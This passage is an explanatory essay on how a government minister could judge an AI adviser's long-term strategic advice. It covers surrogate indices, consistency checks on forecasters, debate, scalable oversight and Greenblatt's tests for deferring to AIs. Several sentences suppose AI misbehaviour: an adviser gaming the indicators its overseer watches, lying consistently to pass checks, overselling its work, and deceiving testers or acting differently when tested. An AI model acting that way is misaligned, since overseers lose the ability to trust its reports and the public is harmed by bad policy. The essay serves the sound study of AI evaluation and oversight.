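Their method needs two sets of data. One comes from a trial, such as an experiment with smaller school classes, where researchers know which pupils were in small classes and how they did in tests soon afterwards, but not whether they later graduated. The other comes from older records of different pupils, which include test scores and graduation but not class size. The surrogate index is the chance of graduating that the older records would predict from a pupil's test scores. In the simplest case, the estimated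 long-term effect is

effect = γ₁ × (change in maths score) + γ₂ × (change in reading score)

where each γ is the difference in graduation that goes with one extra point on that test in the older records. If small classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2, and the γs are 0.5 and 1, the estimated effect is a rise of 4 percentage points in graduation.

The key assumption is that the action affects the long-term outcome only through the indicators. More precisely, once researchers know a pupil's test scores and background, knowing the class size must not help them predict graduation. If small classes also make pupils more confident, and confidence helps them graduate, the assumption is false and the index misses part of the effect. Researchers must also assume that test scores predict graduation equally well for pupils in the trial and pupils in the older records.

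Athey and colleagues tried the method on a job-training programme for welfare recipients that began in California in the 1980s. They had nine years of results from a randomised trial in Riverside but set the later years aside. They then used the early results, together with records from three other places, to predict the programme's average effect on employment. The true effect was a rise of 6.4 percentage points.

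| Early results used | Effect if the early gain simply continued | Effect estimated by the surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 9 months | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 18 months | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 3 years | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

An estimate from 18 months of data came close to the nine-year result, while assuming that the early gain would last would have given an answer that was wrong by almost a factor of two. But someone with only the early data could not have known that 18 months was long enough and three months was not. Athey and colleagues therefore propose a library of indexes that have matched known long-term effects in several studies. Such a library is realistic for job training because governments have run enough programmes, but they have run far fewer national reactor programmes, and rarely as experiments.

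### When only the indicator moves

An example from the minister's own field shows how the key assumption can fail. The adviser recommends paying reactor builders a bonus for meeting early construction milestones on time. Records of past projects show that a 10-point difference in the share of milestones met goes with a 5-point difference in the share of projects that finish within budget. The government tries the bonus at randomly chosen sites, and the share of milestones met rises from 60% to 70%. The index gives

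0.5 × 10 = 5 points

so the minister expects 5 more projects in every 100 to finish within budget.

The true gain from the bonus is zero. In the past, meeting milestones was a sign of low costs because well-managed companies did both. The bonus didn't improve anyone's management, and builders earned it by doing the easy jobs first and putting off the difficult welding.

The minister can't detect this from the trial and the old records. Athey and colleagues prove that their assumptions can't be tested with data of this kind. Testing them would require knowing the bonus, the milestones and the final cost for the same projects, which means waiting for the projects to finish.

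Using several indicators reduces the danger. Athey and colleagues give the example of a company that judges advertisements by clicks, because people who clicked on its earlier, informative advertisements often bought the product. A misleading advertisement will also attract clicks, but the visitors soon leave, so the company should also measure how long visitors stay on its website. The minister could count the defects that inspectors find and the money spent per completed job. With these figures, the minister would probably detect the builders' trick, but wouldn't detect a weakness that first appears in year fifteen.

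If an AI adviser learns which indicators the minister watches, it can recommend policies that improve those indicators, whether or not the policies help the country.

### What online companies have learned

Large online companies have more experience than any government with estimating long-term effects from short-term results. Many run over 10,000 experiments a year, each usually lasting a few weeks, although they care about effects over months or years. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop on this problem with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities.

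Most of the experts thought early results rarely point in the wrong direction. An analysis of 200 Netflix experiments found that the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. Effects that reverse are probably overrepresented in published studies because they make more interesting reading.

The exceptions tend to involve quality. Facebook switched off some of its defences against clickbait and other low-quality material for a random group of users. These users were more active by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. When Microsoft's search engine Bing deliberately showed some people worse results, they searched more at first because they had to keep rewording their queries, then gradually came back less often. A manager who looked only at early activity would have drawn the wrong conclusion in both cases.

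One participant described a failure much like that of the builders' bonus. A company may find that people who are active a week after an experiment begins also tend to be active after two months. If it then sends everyone a notification every seven days, activity at one week will rise, but it may no longer predict later activity.

The experts agreed that validating a surrogate index requires at least some long experiments. They also warned that an index based on experiments with notifications could be very misleading if used to judge changes to the order in which users see posts. Error margins give little protection because they cover statistical noise but not the chance that the key assumption is false.

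These findings support using early indicators for decisions that people make often and can reverse. But "long term" in the Netflix figures means two months, and a company that makes a mistake can switch the feature off. The minister has no set of completed twenty-year experiments to validate an index for reactors.

### Answers that contradict each other

Another method is to ask the adviser several related questions and look for contradictions. This doesn't require knowing the outcome, so it works over any time horizon. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a forecaster that assigns both the Republican and the Democratic party a 60% chance of winning the same election. The two probabilities add up to more than 100%, so at least one must be too high.

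One measure of a contradiction's size is the profit a bettor could guarantee from it. If the forecaster will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the Republicans win, and 60 cents for a similar ticket on the Democrats, the bettor sells the forecaster both tickets for $1.20. At most one party can win, so the bettor pays out no more than $1 and keeps at least 20 cents.

Paleka and colleagues used ten rules of this kind. Four of them are easy to apply to reactors:

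| Rule | A forecast that breaks it |
|---|---|
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 60% that the programme finishes by 2046, and 60% that it doesn't |
| If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | 20% that a government cancels it within five years, but 15% within twenty |
| P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 50% that it finishes and 80% that electricity is then cheap, but 60% that both happen |
| P(A) = P(A if B) × P(B) + P(A if not B) × P(not B) | 90% success if interest rates stay low, 50% if they rise, an even chance of each, but 80% overall |

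Among the AI models that Paleka and colleagues tested, those with fewer contradictions generally had better Brier scores once the answers were known. The correlation was above 0.9 for some rules, including the conditional probability rule in the third row, but other rules gave little information about accuracy. This may be partly because some rules are easy to satisfy without any knowledge. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question obeys every rule in the table except the third, which it breaks because 50% × 50% is 25%, not 50%.

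A consistent forecast can still be wrong, even if consistency and accuracy are strongly correlated across models. Better models tend to be better at many things at once, including logic and knowledge of the world. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to remove contradictions. It became more consistent on the rules it targeted but not on other rules, and its forecasts were no more accurate.

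*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (November 2026) describes a newer method that has done better. The system reviews the reasoning behind conflicting forecasts before changing the numbers, which improved both consistency and accuracy. The paper still treats contradictions as an important weakness of AI forecasters, but *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models already understood, for example, that two outcomes could not both happen. The two findings may be compatible, because it is easier to see that only one candidate can win than to keep a long series of related forecasts in agreement. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) studied stock market forecasts and found that models differed more in consistency than in accuracy, and that the more consistent models were generally more accurate.

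Consistency checks can't detect an error that all of an adviser's forecasts share. Suppose the adviser uses the earlier figure of a 2% yearly chance that a future government cancels the reactors, when the true figure is 5%. All its forecasts will agree with the resulting 33% chance of cancellation over twenty years, but the true chance is 64%. A misaligned adviser could also pass these checks by lying consistently.

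Passing the checks may also become weaker evidence of an adviser's general skill if a company trains the adviser to pass them. Several studies reviewed in *Revealed Rationality* (2026) show that training can make models' probabilities more consistent. That is still an improvement, since a minister can't act sensibly on contradictory forecasts.

Paleka and colleagues also published 3,000 checks on forecasts of events up to 2028, and the minister could write similar ones for 2046 now. He could also test recommendations by asking in one conversation whether to approve the programme and in another whether to reject it, or by posing first as a supporter and then as an opponent. If the advice changes with the wording, he has a reason to distrust it, even if he doesn't know which answer is right.

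### Old decisions with known results

The minister could also test the adviser on a past decision and compare its recommendation with what happened. For instance, an examiner could give the adviser the information French ministers had when France committed itself to a large reactor programme in 1974, and ask what they should have done.

The adviser has probably read fifty years of argument about how the French programme turned out, so it could answer from memory. If a test has twenty old decisions with two possible answers each, an adviser with no strategic skill might still remember the usual verdict on twelve. It would answer those correctly and guess the other eight, getting 16 right on average, or 80%. Removing the names of countries and people may not help, because a well-read model can recognise the case from its details.

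Paleka and colleagues note that testing AI forecasters on past events is difficult when nobody outside the company knows what is in the training data. Examiners can avoid the problem by using only decisions made after the training data ends, but then they can't test long time horizons. If an adviser's data ends in 2025, those decisions have had at most about a year to play out. To test twenty-year advice fairly, developers would need a model trained only on text from before about 2005. They could build one, but it would be a different model from the one the minister uses, so its success would be only indirect evidence about the minister's model.

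There are also few past decisions to test advice on. Someone who guesses on twenty yes-or-no decisions has about a 6% chance of getting at least 14 right, so a score of 70% would not quite rule out luck. To mark the French decision as right, an examiner must also estimate what France would have paid for coal and gas instead, and experts may disagree about that.

The method is better at exposing particular faults. Examiners can check whether the adviser failed to ask for the information that proved important, or gave the same recommendation to twenty countries in very different circumstances.

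### Breaking the question into parts

The remaining methods rely on human judgment but try to make the judging easier. In one form of scalable oversight, the minister can divide the reactor question into smaller ones, such as how long similar reactors took to build, what the loans will cost and how much electricity the country will need. An engineer can check the building times against records, and a banker can check the assumptions about interest.

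Bowkis and colleagues point out that some of the smaller questions will still require judgment. Experts may disagree, for example, about how far South Korea's success with reactors applies to a country that has never built one. Dividing the question is still useful if people can judge each part more reliably than the whole. It fails if the smaller questions leave out something important, such as the chance that a future government cancels the programme, because reviewers can then approve every part of a bad plan.

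Small doubts about the parts also add up. If a plan depends on ten claims and reviewers are 95% sure of each, the chance that all ten are true is about 60% if the errors are independent. It is 95% if the claims are either all true or all false, and 50% if no two can be false at once. Reviewers can't tell where in this range the chance lies by checking each claim separately.

### Two models before a judge

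In AI debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question and a person picks the winner. Proponents hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to attack, so a judge who could not find the flaw alone can recognise it when the opposing model points it out.

On the reactor question, one model might argue that nuclear electricity will be cheaper than gas. Its opponent replies that this is true only if each reactor takes less than eight years to build. The first model defends the eight-year figure by citing four recent reactors of the same design, and the opponent says that two of them took twelve years. The dispute about the next twenty years now depends on a fact the judge can look up in public records, without checking the rest of the argument.

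Many disputes still leave the judge with a question of judgment. For example, the models might give the same building times but different answers about whether those four reactors are relevant. The four-month debate about threats to humanity showed that people have the same difficulty without AI. If the two debaters are copies of one model, they may also miss the same problem, and it won't come up in the debate.

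Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing methods such as debate on questions that are easy for experts but hard for other people. The experts supply the right answers, and researchers measure how much better non-experts do with a debate than without one. In another proposed exercise, one team has an AI hide errors in a collection of research papers, and a second team tries to find them with AI help. This would show which kinds of error the second team misses. A minister could commission the same exercise with old energy plans.

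Good results would show that debate can bring non-experts closer to expert level. They would be weaker evidence that debate helps people judge a twenty-year programme, where the experts may be wrong and there is no known correct answer to check against.

### When the parts are right and the whole is wrong

Bowkis and colleagues object mainly to the last step of the existing methods, in which somebody has to put the checked parts back together. Debate was designed for proof-like arguments, whose conclusion is true if every step is true. Strategic advice usually combines probabilities, and the answer depends on how they are related.

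Suppose the adviser says the country will run short of electricity only if the reactors are late, neighbouring countries stop exporting power and gas becomes scarce, all at once. It gives each event a 10% chance. Reviewers check each forecast separately, and all three are correct. The adviser multiplies them and reports a risk of 1 in 1,000.

But there is a 2% chance of a regional war, which would cause all three events at once. The true risk of a shortage is about 2%, twenty times what the adviser reported. Each 10% forecast is still right, because it already includes the chance of war. The consistency checks wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the adviser's figure of one in a thousand would be correct if the three events were unrelated.

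Reviewers could look for such links by comparing the forecasts in pairs, but Bowkis and colleagues warn that this isn't always enough. Two tosses of a fair coin show why. Knowing the first result doesn't help predict the second, or whether the two will match. But anyone who knows the first result and whether the two match can work out the second. Three pieces of evidence can be related in the same way even though every pair looks independent.

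Safety engineers sometimes draw a network of the assumptions behind each piece of evidence, which makes shared assumptions easier to see. An adviser could also base its case on fewer pieces of evidence, but the minister would then have to trust the adviser to choose the right ones.

A more direct test is to score the adviser's forecasts of events that tend to happen together, as Bowkis and colleagues propose for AI research agents. One of the minister's forty questions could have been how likely gas prices and electricity demand were to both rise in the same month. Such questions can be answered soon, and they test a skill that the reactor decision needs, though they would not show whether the adviser had thought of the war.

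### Training on easier tasks

A company can train the adviser on easier tasks, instead of improving the judges, and rely on it to apply what it learns to harder ones. In the earlier reactor example, the easier task was forecasting construction costs a year ahead. Bowkis and colleagues give an example from AI safety, where developers want a model to design experiments that reveal whether another model is honest. They could train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, since they can score those predictions. But if the tests measure honesty poorly, the model will learn to predict flawed results.

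Researchers can test a training method on problems that people have already solved. They train copies of a model on different easy tasks, such as forecasting or mathematics, then compare how well the copies do on hard research problems whose solutions appeared after the training data ended. If forecasting practice helps more than mathematics practice across many of these problems, researchers have some reason to prefer it for a problem without a known solution. The unsolved problem may still differ from the solved ones in a way that changes which practice helps more, just as the bonus made new building projects differ from old ones.

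### Greenblatt's tests for strategic trust

In February 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, the researcher who described AI models overselling their work, considered what tests an AI would have to pass before people left strategic decisions to it. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* discusses AI companies that might hand over to AIs nearly all the work of making later models safe, including choosing the overall strategy. Greenblatt thinks doing this in a hurry would be very risky and would much prefer that companies had more time. But he expects they may not, so he asks how they could make it less risky.

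He proposes several kinds of test:

- *A similar field.* Developers remove a subject that people understand well, such as part of string theory, from an AI's training data and see whether it can make progress there by itself.
- *Unpublished work.* Two research groups, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center on Long-Term Risk, have unpublished research of a hard-to-check kind. An AI that has never read it could try to reproduce or improve on it.
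- *Trial work.* People give the AI real tasks of the kind they want to hand over, starting with less dangerous ones, and watch how it does.
- *Forecasting without practice.* Developers never train the AI to forecast, then ask it to forecast as well as it can with plenty of resources. A good strategist might, for example, train a copy of itself for the job.

If a company has trained its adviser on thousands of forecasting questions, a good forecast may show only that the training improved the adviser's forecasting. To use forecasts as evidence of broader judgment, the company has to keep some kinds of question out of training and test the adviser on those.

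Greenblatt also wants developers to measure how much an AI's good behaviour depends on the quality of its supervision. They would train several versions under stronger and weaker supervision, judge them by a better standard than any used in training, and extrapolate the trend to tasks that nobody can supervise well. In the minister's case, a company might train three advisers with reviewers who spend ten minutes, two hours or two days on each strategy paper. A panel would then spend two weeks judging each paper the trained advisers produce. If the three advisers score 50, 65 and 80, the advice depends heavily on the quality of the review, and the company should worry about questions that even the panel can't judge. Scores of 78, 79 and 80 would be much more reassuring.

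That comparison still relies on the panel. If its members share a mistaken belief about reactors, all three advisers could learn the mistake and get high scores. Greenblatt accepts that human judgment may be poor in such fields and that more effort doesn't always improve it. He thinks developers could get some warning by choosing methods with one set of tests and then using a different, more expensive set to see how much of the apparent progress was real.

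The length of the work worries him less, because AIs that worked fifty times as fast as people could finish the equivalent of several years' work in a trial lasting weeks. The harder problem is that people might need months or years to check the result. An energy adviser's work also involves a delay that more computing can't shorten, because the reactors will take just as long to build and age.

Greenblatt expects these tests to provide useful information but not high assurance. He also thinks good strategic decisions are harder to test with historical examples than research progress is. If strategy turned out to be the only thing developers couldn't test, he would have people keep making strategic decisions for a while, even though this is slower, and use AI to look for a better solution.

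These tests all assume that someone has separately established that the AI is not deliberately deceiving its testers or behaving differently because it recognises a test. Otherwise, good results could come from an adviser like the patient enemy in Sobel's model. Greenblatt regards ruling out deception as a large part of the difficulty.

### The same doubt about human strategists

Defenders of AI advisers might reply that people already accept strategic advice from humans who have passed none of these tests. The minister's officials have no scored record on twenty-year programmes. Seniority is also weak evidence of strategic judgment, because senior officials and company directors get their positions through many other skills as well as strategy, such as managing people and getting things done.

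On this view, AI strategists are easier to assess than human ones. Examiners can set an AI thousands of questions, have it play complicated strategy games, or ask it to predict what a panel of experts will conclude after a month of study. They can also repeat a test with one fact changed and see whether the advice changes as it should. Few prominent human advisers would agree to such tests, and those who did would remember the earlier version of a repeated question, which could affect their second answer.

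Strategy games are a limited test because they have fixed rules and a clear winner, while people disagree about what would count as success in energy policy. Predicting experts' conclusions is also a limited test, because an AI that does it perfectly will reproduce their errors. Still, human judgment is a reasonable standard for deciding how much proof to demand of an AI. Greenblatt thinks that AI with judgment as good as that of thoughtful safety researchers would probably be enough, even though those researchers disagree widely with one another, because a plan run by people would have the same disagreements.

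Employers can learn a lot about a person from a few weeks of trial work because they have long experience of how human abilities and motives go together. Redwood Research notes that people have much less experience of how AI systems vary. An official who gives careful, sensible answers about gas storage is unlikely to be very bad at noticing obvious flaws in a reactor plan. An AI that answers equally well might be, and nobody yet has enough experience to say how often that happens.

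The minister can compare his officials with the AI by giving both the same tests. Each could answer the consistency questions, advise on unfamiliar past decisions and forecast the first three years of the programme. Reviewers would grade the answers without knowing who wrote them. If the officials contradict themselves more often and forecast worse, the minister has little reason to prefer their advice just because it comes from people. Even if the AI does better on every test, he still has to decide how closely the tests resemble the reactor question.
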